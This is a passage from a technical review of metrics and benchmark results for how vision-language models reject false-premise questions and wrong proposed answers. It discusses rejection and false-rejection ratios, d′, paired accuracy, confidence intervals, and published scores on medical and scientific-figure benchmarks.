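| Correct answers | 20 (10%) | 140 (70%) |

Pooling the two kinds of hallucinated item makes Model B look much better than Model A, because B rejects 310 of the 400 (77.5%) and A rejects 200 (50%). But B also rejects 70% of the sound questions and 70% of the correct answers. Its rejection ratio exceeds its false rejection ratio by only 5 points for questions and 10 points for answers, compared with 20 and 60 points for A.

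B rejects more than A, but it is also worse at telling hallucinated items from valid ones. Suppose we randomly rejected two thirds of the items that A accepted. A's false rejection ratios would rise to 70%, the same as B's, and its rejection ratios would be about 77% for hallucinated questions and 90% for hallucinated answers, compared with B's 75% and 80%.

The pooled ratio also depends on the mix of items:

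pooled ratio = q × question-side ratio + (1 − q) × answer-side ratio

where q is the share of the hallucinated items that are questions. With 100 hallucinated questions and 300 hallucinated answers, A would reject 30 and 210 of them, and its pooled ratio would be 60% instead of 50%, although its behaviour had not changed. With 300 questions and 100 answers, it would be 40%. B's pooled ratio would stay between 76% and 79%, because its two ratios are close together.

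Comparing pooled ratios from different benchmarks can therefore put models in the wrong order. A third model that rejected 35% of hallucinated questions and 75% of hallucinated answers would beat A on both. Yet it would score 45% on a test with 300 questions and 100 answers, while A scored 60% on the opposite mix. Testers can avoid this by publishing the two ratios separately. If they need a single number, they can average the two with equal weight, which removes the effect of the mix.

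### Unclear replies and safety refusals

Some replies neither accept nor reject the item. Suppose that A gave unclear replies to 20 of the 140 hallucinated questions it didn't reject, such as "It might be blue, if that's a cat." Its ratio then depends on how the tester treats them:

- 60 ÷ 200 = 30% if unclear replies count as failures
- 60 ÷ 180 = 33% if the tester leaves them out
- 80 ÷ 200 = 40% if they count as rejections

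A reader can allow for unclear replies if the tester keeps them in the denominator, reports how many there were, and gives the lowest and highest possible ratios. The tester also has to apply the same rule to items without hallucinations.

A scoring rule can miss a clear refusal. In tests of text-only models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that models declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies and only later in another 7.7%. A grader that checked only the first sentence would miss more than a third of the refusals overall, and nearly all of them for three of the models.

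Removing refusals before scoring creates a different problem. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in text, removed any response shorter than 50 characters as a refusal. On a test of rejection, the same rule would discard both "Blue", which is a failure to reject, and "There is no cat", which is a correct rejection.

In a safety refusal, the model declines because of a policy, such as one against identifying people, rather than because it objects to the item. Evaluations have scored these refusals in opposite ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts to ask models about invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, and *HalluLens* gave them credit as if they had recognised the invented ones. *Visual Reasoning Evaluation of Grok, Deepseek's Janus, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral, and ChatGPT*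 (Jegham, Abdelatti and Hendawi, 2025) marked a model wrong on any item whose image it would not accept.

Neither treatment shows whether the model noticed an error. It is better to keep safety refusals in the denominator without counting them as rejections, and to report their number for all four sets. Matched items help identify the cause of a refusal. If a model refuses both a hallucinated question and its sound counterpart, the falsehood is probably not the reason.

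### Balanced accuracy and d′

Balanced accuracy combines a rejection ratio with the false rejection ratio from the matching sound items:

balanced accuracy = (rejection ratio + 1 − false rejection ratio) ÷ 2

A model scores about 50% if it rejects everything, rejects nothing, or decides at random. The table gives this measure and three others for the invented models.

| Measure | A, questions | A, answers | B, questions | B, answers |
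|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 80% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 0.76 | 1.81 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Criterion c | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| Paired accuracy (possible range) | 20–30% | 60–70% | 5–30% | 10–30% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, so it can hide a difference that matters to users. KnowHal's overall score similarly averages accuracy on sound and misleading questions. Li and colleagues report overall scores of 67.9% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 65.7% for Qwen-VL-Max, but Gemini scored 12.7 points higher on sound questions and 8.3 points lower on misleading ones.

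The sensitivity index d′, which the section on wrong answers applied to HumbleBench, treats each decision as a comparison between some amount of evidence and a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of item, in units of their spread. For questions, Model A's value is

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76

The criterion c measures where the model puts the threshold:

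c = −½ × [z(rejection ratio) + z(false rejection ratio)]

When rejection is the response of interest, a positive c means the model is reluctant to reject and a negative c means it rejects readily. A and B have c values with opposite signs. The sign has the opposite meaning in papers that treat answering or acting as the response of interest.

Two models with the same gap in percentage points can have different d′ values. A model that rejects 11% of hallucinated answers and 1% of correct ones has a gap of 10 points, the same as B. Its d′ is 1.10, compared with 0.32 for B, because going from 1% to 11% takes a larger shift on the normal curve than going from 70% to 80%.

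If a model rejects none or all of the items in a set, z is infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a standard correction that replaces each ratio with

(rejections + 0.5) ÷ (items + 1)

With this correction, d′ depends partly on the size of the test. A model that made no mistakes would get about 5.6 with 200 items in each set and 4.5 with 40, so the scores of near-perfect models aren't comparable across tests of different sizes.

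Changing the prompt can shift c without much effect on d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift the response bias of language models in text-based judgements. In the 14 comparisons where responses were not already close to all "yes" or all "no", c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals of unsafe requests. HumbleBench's instruction to be cautious had a similar effect on vision-language models. A rejection ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and two ratios may differ only because the prompts did.

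### Paired accuracy

Paired accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the model rejects the hallucinated item and handles the sound one correctly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test text-based agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should complete and a slightly altered version that it should decline. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%. An agent that declines at random with probability p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

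The totals for the invented models give only a range for paired accuracy. Model A rejected 60 hallucinated questions and 20 sound ones. If all 20 sound ones were counterparts of hallucinated questions that it also rejected, it got 40 of the 200 pairs right. If none were, it got 60 right. These limits and the ranges in the table assume that A correctly answered every sound question it accepted, and wrong answers would lower them.

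B's range for questions is 5% to 30%, so it could equal A's best score. But to get 60 pairs right, B would also have to get 50 pairs backwards, accepting the hallucinated question and rejecting the sound one. The number of pairs right minus the number backwards always equals the difference between the two rejection counts, which for B is 150 − 140 = 10. Reporting the number of backwards pairs alongside paired accuracy would show when a model does this.

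Poor performance on the sound items can also lower paired accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks the agent correctly declined, counting only pairs in which it completed the other task. The same calculation would help with vision-language models that can't read the image well enough to answer the sound question.

### How often a rejection is right in use

Half of the items in the invented test are hallucinated. In ordinary use the share may be much smaller, and then even a low false rejection ratio produces many unnecessary rejections. If h is the share of hallucinated items that the model receives, the share of its rejections that are right is

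h × rejection ratio ÷ [h × rejection ratio + (1 − h) × false rejection ratio]

| Share of items that are hallucinated | A, questions | B, questions | A, answers | B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 52% | 88% | 53% |
| 10% | 25% | 11% | 44% | 11% |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 7% | 1% |

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 100 are hallucinated. Model A rejects 30 of the hallucinated questions and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only a quarter of its 120 rejections are correct. Model B rejects 75 hallucinated questions and 630 sound ones.

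B accepts fewer hallucinated questions than A (25 against 70), but it also accepts far fewer questions overall (295 against 880). Hallucinated questions make up 8.5% of the questions B accepts, compared with 8.0% for A, so a user who gets an answer from B has slightly more reason to suspect that the question was hallucinated.

The calculation assumes that the false questions users ask are as easy to detect as those in the test. If users' mistakes are subtler, the model will catch fewer of them, and a smaller share of its rejections will be correct.

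### Confidence intervals

A ratio from a small test could easily have been different with other items of the same kind. Jegham, Abdelatti and Hendawi's evaluation shows how large this uncertainty can be. They gave nine models 120 multiple-choice questions about sets of images. In 40 of them, they removed or altered the right answer, so the correct choice was "None of the choices provided". These 40 questions mainly test whether models reject hallucinated answers.

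Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the reject option for 20 of the 40. A standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for such a ratio is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed ratio, n is the number of items and z is 1.96. For 20 out of 40, it runs from 35% to 65%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new sets of 40 similar questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the ratio that the model would reach on an unlimited supply of them.

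Jegham and colleagues also report how often each model chose the reject option across all 120 questions. Subtracting a model's correct rejections from its total rejections gives the number of false rejections among the other 80 questions.

| Model | Correct rejections (of 40) | 95% interval | False rejections (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 34 (85%) | 71–93% | 17 (21%) |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 4 (5%) |
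| Grok 3 | 21 (52.5%) | 37–67% | 24 (30%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21 (52.5%) | 37–67% | 12 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 (50%) | 35–65% | 6 (7.5%) |
| Janus 1B | 2 (5%) | 1–17% | 3 (4%) |

Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same rejection ratio, but Grok 3 made four times as many false rejections. QVQ-72B-Preview rejected the most wrong answers, although ChatGPT-o1 had a higher d′ (2.17 against 1.83). With so few items, neither of those two models is clearly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

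A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval for Gemini but fails near 0% and 100%. For Janus 1B, its interval runs from −2% to 12%. For a model with 0 correct rejections out of 40, its interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval extends to 9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the simpler formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

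Large tests need care too, because the formulas treat every item as independent. KnowHal has four misleading questions about each image, and a model that misreads the image may get all four wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals ignoring such groups are unreliable. When these intervals are wrong, they are usually too narrow, because they treat 400 questions about 100 images as if they carried as much information as 400 questions about 400 images.

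Matching also affects the uncertainty about a difference. Model B's 5-point gap on questions has an interval of about −4 to 14 points if its decisions on the two members of a pair are unrelated, so B may be unable to detect hallucinated questions. If all 140 sound questions it rejected were counterparts of hallucinated questions that it also rejected, the interval would be roughly 2 to 8 points. Testers therefore need to record results pair by pair. They also need item-by-item results to compare two models on the same items, because the informative items are those that only one model got right.

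A tester needs about 385 independent items to measure a ratio near 50% to within 5 percentage points. Adding items doesn't correct errors in the answer key.

### Similar names for different quantities

Several published measures sound like a rejection ratio or its opposite but use a different numerator or denominator. One way to compare them is to calculate what a model that declined every item would score on each.

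| Measure | Definition | Score for always declining |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 0% |
| Answer accuracy | Correct answers ÷ questions answered | Undefined |
| Self-awareness rate | Questions declined ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% |
| False acceptance rate | Invented things treated as real ÷ all invented things | 0%, the best score |
| Prediction rejection ratio | Improvement from discarding uncertain outputs ÷ the best possible improvement | Does not apply |

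The first two come from *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests low-level perception of properties such as blur, noise and lighting. Every question in the test is sound, and the options include both the right answer and "I don't know". Choosing "I don't know" therefore indicates ignorance rather than rejection of something false. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) used the same single-image questions and added the self-awareness rate.

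The percentages in the two papers fit a set of 1,098 yes-or-no questions, of which GPT-4o got 764 right and 293 wrong and declined 41. Its scores are then:

- answer rate: 1,057 ÷ 1,098 = 96.3%
- answer accuracy: 764 ÷ 1,057 = 72.3%
- self-awareness rate: 41 ÷ 334 = 12.3%

The 2024 paper gives GPT-4o's answer rate as 98.5%. The difference appears to come from how it counted refusals. The team asked each declined question again without the "I don't know" option and classed the refusal as appropriate only if the model then chose a wrong answer. GPT-4o chose a wrong answer for 16 of the 41 questions it had declined, and subtracting only those 16 reproduces the published rate.

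GPT-4o was right on the other 25 when it had to choose. The paper treats a right answer as proof of knowledge, but random guessing would get about 20 of 41 yes-or-no questions right, so some of the 25 refusals were probably appropriate too.

The 2024 paper also treats a low answer rate as a sign of strong self-awareness. But the rate falls whenever a model declines more often, whether or not it knows the answers, so a low rate alone isn't enough to establish self-awareness. The self-awareness rate has a similar weakness because its numerator includes refusals of questions the model could have answered. A model that declined everything would therefore get a perfect score.

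HalluLens's false acceptance rate is closer to the measures defined here. It is the share of invented things that a model describes as if they existed, so it equals 1 minus a rejection ratio. One sentence in the paper reverses this definition, giving the rate as the share that the model does not believe exist, but the results make sense only if lower is better. For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues used a judge model that agreed with people on 94.8% of verdicts.

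The false acceptance rate can mislead when read alone. Averaged over HalluLens's two sets of invented names, it was 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B and 42.3% for GPT-4o. But on a separate test of answerable factual questions, Llama declined 56.8% and GPT-4o only 4.1%. If the two tests had used matching items, d′ would be 1.31 for Llama and 1.93 for GPT-4o, which would rank GPT-4o higher. The items did not match, so these d′ values can't be used to rank the models.

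The prediction rejection ratio measures how well an uncertainty score ranks a model's outputs. It is used in selective prediction, in which a system discards the outputs that seem most uncertain and keeps the rest. Its name is the most misleading of the rejection ratios, because the model itself doesn't reject anything. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains that a ratio of 1 means the ranking is perfect and 0 means it is no better than random. A negative ratio means the score tends to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones.

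Suppose a model gives four answers, one of which is wrong, and the score ranks the wrong one as the second most uncertain. Discarding one answer at a time changes the accuracy of the rest:

| Answers discarded | With this ranking | With a perfect ranking | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Relative to random discarding, this ranking changes accuracy by −8.3, 25 and 25 points, for a total gain of 41.7. A perfect ranking gains 75 points, so the ratio is 41.7 ÷ 75 = 0.56. Researchers apply the same principle to areas under curves.

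The ratio depends on where the calculation stops. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after discarding half of the outputs, because discarding more is rarely practical. In the example, stopping there would reduce the ratio to 16.7 ÷ 50 = 0.33. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) stops at 10% for one collection of recordings and 30% for a noisier one, roughly matching how often the models hallucinated on each.

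*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) applies the prediction rejection ratio to vision-language models, partly because the ratio is largely independent of a model's accuracy. A model that always described the collar of a cat that isn't in the image could still score close to 1, as long as its uncertainty was higher for those descriptions than for its correct answers.

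## Results from benchmarks that test both error types

An ideal comparison of the two error types would use questions and answers that experts had judged wrong, with the questions and answers in separate sets. It would match each item with a sound one and report a rejection ratio for each set. No published benchmark appears to do all of this. Gut-VLM has expert verdicts on answers but not on questions, and the chemists who checked ChemExplain's rejected questions found them poor rather than false. KnowHal has planted errors only in its questions, and HumbleBench, from *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, covers only wrong answers.

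*MMPCBench* (2026) separates refusals of flawed inputs from unsupported refusals of valid ones. Models refused only 3.50% to 13.57% of the flawed inputs. They could also correct the flaw or ask for clarification, so they didn't necessarily accept all the others.

The comparison therefore rests mainly on planted errors, which testers made by changing the question, the image or the options in sound items. In DetailVerifyBench, models found planted errors in captions much more easily than natural ones. If planting makes one side of the comparison easier than the other, it will distort the gap between them.

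### Absent answers, mismatched options and wrong images

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built three sets of unsolvable items from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of abilities such as reading text and locating objects. The table illustrates the three sets with the photo of the brown dog on the red sofa.

| Set | Items | Example | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 820 | What colour is the sofa? Blue, green or grey | Answer |
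| Incompatible answer set | 919 | What colour is the sofa? Tokyo, Lima or Oslo | Borderline |
| Incompatible image and question | 356 | What colour is the sofa? (shown with a photo of a harbour) | Question |

Every item has a solvable counterpart with the original options or the original image.

Under the rule of judging the question first, an incompatible answer set counts as an answer error, since the photo still supports the question about the sofa's colour. But a model can reject "Tokyo" just by comparing the question with the options, whereas it has to look at the sofa to reject "blue". A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model can reject a plausible wrong answer.

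The team removed 13% of MMBench's questions because a model could answer them without the image. They also checked the altered items by hand. For example, they dropped a question if deleting "friends" from its options left "colleagues". For the wrong-image set, they excluded questions that make sense with any picture, such as "How many dogs are in this picture?"

Models saw each question several times with the options in different orders, and got credit only if they chose correctly every time. The main measure was paired accuracy, which Miyai and colleagues call dual accuracy. The table gives the results when the prompt included a reject option, which was "None of the above" for the first two sets and "The image and question are irrelevant" for the third.

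| Model | Absent answer | Incompatible answer set | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 50.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 40.1% | 48.6% | 57.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 29.9% | 22.6% | 50.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.2% | 29.8% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.8% | 46.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 17.2% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| CogVLM-17B | 39.3% | 18.3% | 19.4% |

Six of these seven models, all now outdated, did better with wrong images than with absent answers, although LLaVA-1.5 did so by only half a point. The difficulty of the solvable questions doesn't explain the difference. With a prompt chosen to maximise ordinary accuracy, all seven models scored lower on the solvable counterparts of the wrong-image items than on those of the absent-answer items, which should have lowered paired accuracy for the wrong-image items.

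The gap between scores on absent answers and wrong images depended heavily on the prompt. With no hint that it could reject the item, LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored almost the same on absent answers (53.2%) and wrong images (53.4%). Adding a reject option widened the gap to 21 points, mostly because the model did much worse on absent answers. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the model's training data lacked questions whose right answer was "None of the above". When they instead instructed the model to reject an unsolvable item, it scored 55.2% on absent answers and 72.5% on wrong images.

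The instruction also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. In the absent-answer test, CogVLM's accuracy on ordinary questions about celebrities fell from 87.2% to 8.5%, while its success rate on the unsolvable versions rose from 0% to 93.6%. It was rejecting almost every question, and its overall paired accuracy was only 3.8%.

On the celebrity items, GPT-4V without a hint handled 89.4% of the absent-answer items correctly but only 56.4% of the ordinary ones, well below most of the other models. It probably refused to identify some of the people for safety reasons. The scoring accepted "I cannot answer" as a correct rejection, so such refusals would have raised its score on the absent-answer items.

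The absent-answer set also allowed a second way to succeed. If the options were blue, green and grey and the model wrote "red", the answer counted as correct. This is reasonable because the model hadn't accepted a wrong option, but the wrong-image set had no equivalent.

#### Does learning to reject one error help with the others?

Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-34B on solvable questions mixed with one kind of unsolvable question at a time. The table shows the share of unsolvable items in each test that the model then handled correctly.

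| Unsolvable items in training | Absent answer | Incompatible answer set | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answers | 73.9% | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| Incompatible answer sets | 46.7% | 96.1% | 32.0% |
| Wrong images | 55.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% |

After training on absent answers or wrong images, the model handled incompatible answer sets almost perfectly. Training on incompatible answer sets helped much less with the other two problems, as one would expect if the model could spot incompatible answers from the text alone.

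Absent answers were the hardest to learn. Even after training directly on them, the model missed about a quarter of those test items, while it missed 4% of the wrong images after training on those. A final version trained on both kinds had a paired accuracy of 63.8% on absent answers and 70.2% on wrong images. These results come from one model, but they suggest that both kinds need to be tested, even when a model scores high on one.

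### Medical questions from 2024

In *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Kim and Wu (2024) altered multiple-choice questions from three collections of medical images. Their benchmark has 542 fake questions, 817 questions with the wrong image, and 1,000 sound questions in which "None of the above" replaces the right answer.

| Model | Fake question | Wrong image | None of the above |
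|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-vision | 72.9% | 72.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77.9% | 79.7% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.1% | 52.3% | 30.4% |

All three models did worse when they had to reject wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also tested five older LLaVA-based models, which scored below 14% on every set but often failed to reply with one of the listed letters. LLaVA-Med gave an invalid reply to 538 of the 542 fake questions, so its 0.18% accuracy is little evidence of whether it can detect fake questions. Wu and colleagues state that every model had its lowest accuracy on "None of the above", but LLaVA-Med scored slightly higher there (0.20%) than on the fake questions.

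The test itself may have widened the large gap for the three stronger models. In the published examples, the right choice for a fake question or a wrong image is "I do not know", while the right choice for an absent answer is "None of the above". The team's prompt told models not to share false information if they didn't know the answer. This instruction favors "I do not know" and gives models much less reason to choose "None of the above". Adding the instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average across the three sets from 24.4% to 55.4%.

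"I do not know" is also a fitting answer for a model that can't read a medical image. Wu and colleagues gave no score on sound questions, so a model that gave this answer every time would have appeared excellent at rejecting hallucinated questions.

Some of the fake questions were also easy to recognise. One is set in a distant universe and asks which "preposterous and absurd" part of the eye undergoes "a partial decimation of the optical path". A model can reject this question without knowing anything about eyes or looking at the image.

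#### A test with proposed answers as well

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MedVH*, tested rejection with questions about chest X-rays. Three of their tasks are multiple choice, with 500 questions each:

- an unrelated image, for which the right choice is "This is not a suitable question for the image"
- a question about a clinical finding that the image doesn't show, for which the right choice is "The question contains a clinically incorrect premise"
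- a sound question whose right answer is "None of the above"

In a fourth task, the team told the model that a physician had chosen a certain answer and asked it to explain why that answer was correct or incorrect. They used both wrong and correct answers to measure the model's rejection ratio and false rejection ratio for answers.

| Model | Wrong image | False premise | None of the above | Rejected a wrong proposed answer | Rejected a correct proposed answer |
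|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 97.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 74.6% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| CheXagent | 15.4% | 18.2% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| LLM-CXR | 10.4% | 4.6% | 9.4% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | 11.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 93.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4V rejected false premises more often than it chose "None of the above", but the other five models did the opposite. Three of the six models did better on wrong images than on "None of the above" questions, and three did worse. GPT-4V scored 97.8% on wrong images, but that test was easier than it may seem, because many of the images showed a different organ or were not X-rays.

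CheXagent, a model trained for chest X-rays, rejected nearly all the wrong proposed answers but also more than three quarters of the correct ones. MiniGPT-v2 rejected almost every answer. LLaVA-Med rejected correct answers considerably more often than wrong ones.

A model could also reject a wrong answer and still fail to give the right one. When a question came with a wrong answer, the alternative CheXagent proposed was correct only 9.4% of the time. It answered 46.2% of the same questions correctly when no answer was suggested.

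All six models rejected wrong proposed answers more often than they chose "None of the above", and for some the difference was very large. Part of the reason is that a model judging a single answer can guess correctly half the time. The two tasks also drew their questions from different mixes of sources. The answer-side score in MedVH could therefore be well above or well below GPT-4V's 35.6% on false premises, depending on which task is used to measure it.

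Most of the models also had trouble with the valid questions. GPT-4V answered 18.6% to 26.2% correctly in the three multiple-choice baselines, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. If it couldn't read the X-rays, it may have rejected false premises more out of caution than because it recognised that a finding was absent. CheXagent scored higher on the baselines, at 41.0% to 54.0%, but rejected fewer false premises than GPT-4V.

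### False premises and false suggestions in 2026

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, introduced a more balanced medical test called Multi-Med. It has 1,000 image-question pairs covering CT, MRI and chest X-ray scans, heart traces (ECGs) and microscope images of tissue. The items fall into four sets of 250:

- sound baseline questions
- mismatches, where the image is of another kind, such as a question about an ECG paired with a scan
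- incorrect premises, which the question takes for granted
- false suggestions, which state an incorrect clinical claim outright

The mismatches and incorrect premises are errors in the question. False suggestions are the closest equivalent to hallucinated answers, because the model receives a wrong claim and has to avoid accepting it. They aren't an exact equivalent, since a claim that accompanies a question isn't necessarily a proposed answer to it.

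| Model | Sound questions | Mismatch | Incorrect premise | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8% | 97.6% | 74.8% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.8% | 56.4% | 54.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6% | 80.8% | 20.0% | 3.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
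| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models tested did worse on false suggestions than on incorrect premises. The exception was LLaVA-Med, which failed almost every question. MedGemma-4B did worse by only one question, but the gap for the four strongest models was around 50 points, far too large to be due to chance with 250 questions in each set.

Cao and Peng conclude that current models are particularly susceptible to explicit but unsupported clinical claims. Their results are consistent with this, but the question sets also seem to require different amounts of medical knowledge. A model can recognise that a question about a heartbeat doesn't belong with a brain scan without being able to diagnose anything. If resisting a false suggestion means giving the correct diagnosis instead, the model must also solve the clinical problem. GPT-4o answered only 64% of the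 valid questions correctly, so its score on false suggestions would probably have been well below its 83.2% on incorrect premises even if the suggestions had no influence on it.

Asking the same clinical question with and without the false suggestion could separate these explanations. The drop in accuracy would then measure the effect of the suggestion itself. Multi-Med builds its altered questions from its baseline questions, but Cao and Peng report only the average for each set.

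Better medical knowledge doesn't guarantee better rejection. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, got about half of the sound questions right but rejected only 2.4% of incorrect premises. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of the same size, rejected 74.8%. It was also more accurate on the sound questions, but by only 14 points.

Multi-Med's creators checked every question and its answer choices individually, but the paper doesn't say whether they were clinicians. This matters because a supposedly false premise about an ECG or a tissue sample could easily be partly true. The only closed model tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

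### Different false questions about the same figures

The choice of hallucinated question can change a question-side score as much as the choice of model. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested this with 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. Their benchmark, SciFigBench, has three kinds of defective question about each figure:

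- Absent-element questions assume that the figure contains something it doesn't. One asks how some results compare with a benchmark line when the chart has no such line.
- False-value questions start from a wrong number, such as an error count of about 20 where the chart shows 14.
- Unanswerable questions ask for something the figure can't reveal, such as the statistical significance of a difference.

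GPT-4o wrote the questions and people reviewed them. A judge model gave each open-ended reply 1 point for resisting the error, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it or inventing an answer. The averages are not rejection ratios, because a model that hedged every time would score 0.5 without clearly rejecting anything.

| Model | Absent element | False value | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
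| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

All eight models did best on the unanswerable questions. Gemma ranked close to GPT-5.2 on these questions but near the bottom on absent elements.

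Absent elements were the most effective deception for five of the eight models in Oamen and colleagues' scores, although they describe this as true of all eight. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B scored slightly lower on false values, and Phi-4 scored the same on both. Small differences may depend on which model writes the questions. When the team had another model, Mistral Large, write them for 50 of the figures, GPT-5.2's resistance score changed by 0.06, three times the gap between its scores for absent elements and false values.

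Questions that include a false value aren't always hallucinated questions in the strict sense. A request to compare one method's errors with another's still makes sense without the false claim that the first method made about 20 errors, and a model could answer usefully by reading the correct value from the chart. The example with a non-existent benchmark line is a clearer case because without the line there is nothing to compare with.

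The high scores on unanswerable questions seem to contradict MoHoBench, where models refused questions with false premises more often than questions that depended on missing context. But MoHoBench selected questions that strong models had tried to answer, which would have removed the easiest cases of missing information. A question about statistical significance may be one of those easy cases, because a reader familiar with charts knows that most don't show it.

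Another part of SciFigBench supports this explanation. Oamen and colleagues blurred a label that nobody could infer from the rest of the figure and asked about it. GPT-5.2 stated only 8% of the time that it couldn't read the label, although it scored 0.92 on unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 71% of the time, and none of the other six models exceeded 19%. Both tests involve missing information, but a blurred label sits where an answer should be, and the models usually gave one.

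Scores on KnowHal, which uses photographs, show a similar spread. Li and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's average on misleading questions includes 71.9% on those about relations and 27.6% on those testing background knowledge. If a benchmark drew its false questions from only one of these categories, the model's score would depend heavily on which one.

### Whether the gap is consistent

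The table shows published scores averaged over the models tested. For Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the average includes only the three models that mostly gave valid replies. Formats and scoring rules differ between rows, so only scores within the same row can be compared.

| Benchmark | Format | Question side | Answer side | False rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyai and colleagues (7 models) | Multiple choice with a reject option, scored in pairs | Wrong image 42% | Absent answer 33% | Not separate, but false rejections lower the score |
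| Wu and colleagues (3 models) | Multiple choice | Fake question 70%, wrong image 68% | None of the above 28% | No sound items |
| Gu and colleagues (6 models) | Multiple choice | Wrong image 23%, false premise 10% | None of the above 20% | Not given |
| Gu and colleagues (6 models) | Judging one proposed answer | Not tested | Wrong answer rejected 65% | 60% |
| Cao and Peng (10 models) | Multiple choice | Mismatch 65%, incorrect premise 46% | False suggestion 16% | Not given |
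| Oamen and colleagues (8 models) | Open-ended, scored from 0 to 1 | Absent element 0.47, false value 0.52, unanswerable 0.86 | Not tested | Not given |

In three of the four benchmarks that test both error types, most models rejected hallucinated questions more often than wrong answers. MedVH showed the opposite for false premises, and its average was higher for wrong images than for "None of the above" only because of GPT-4V.

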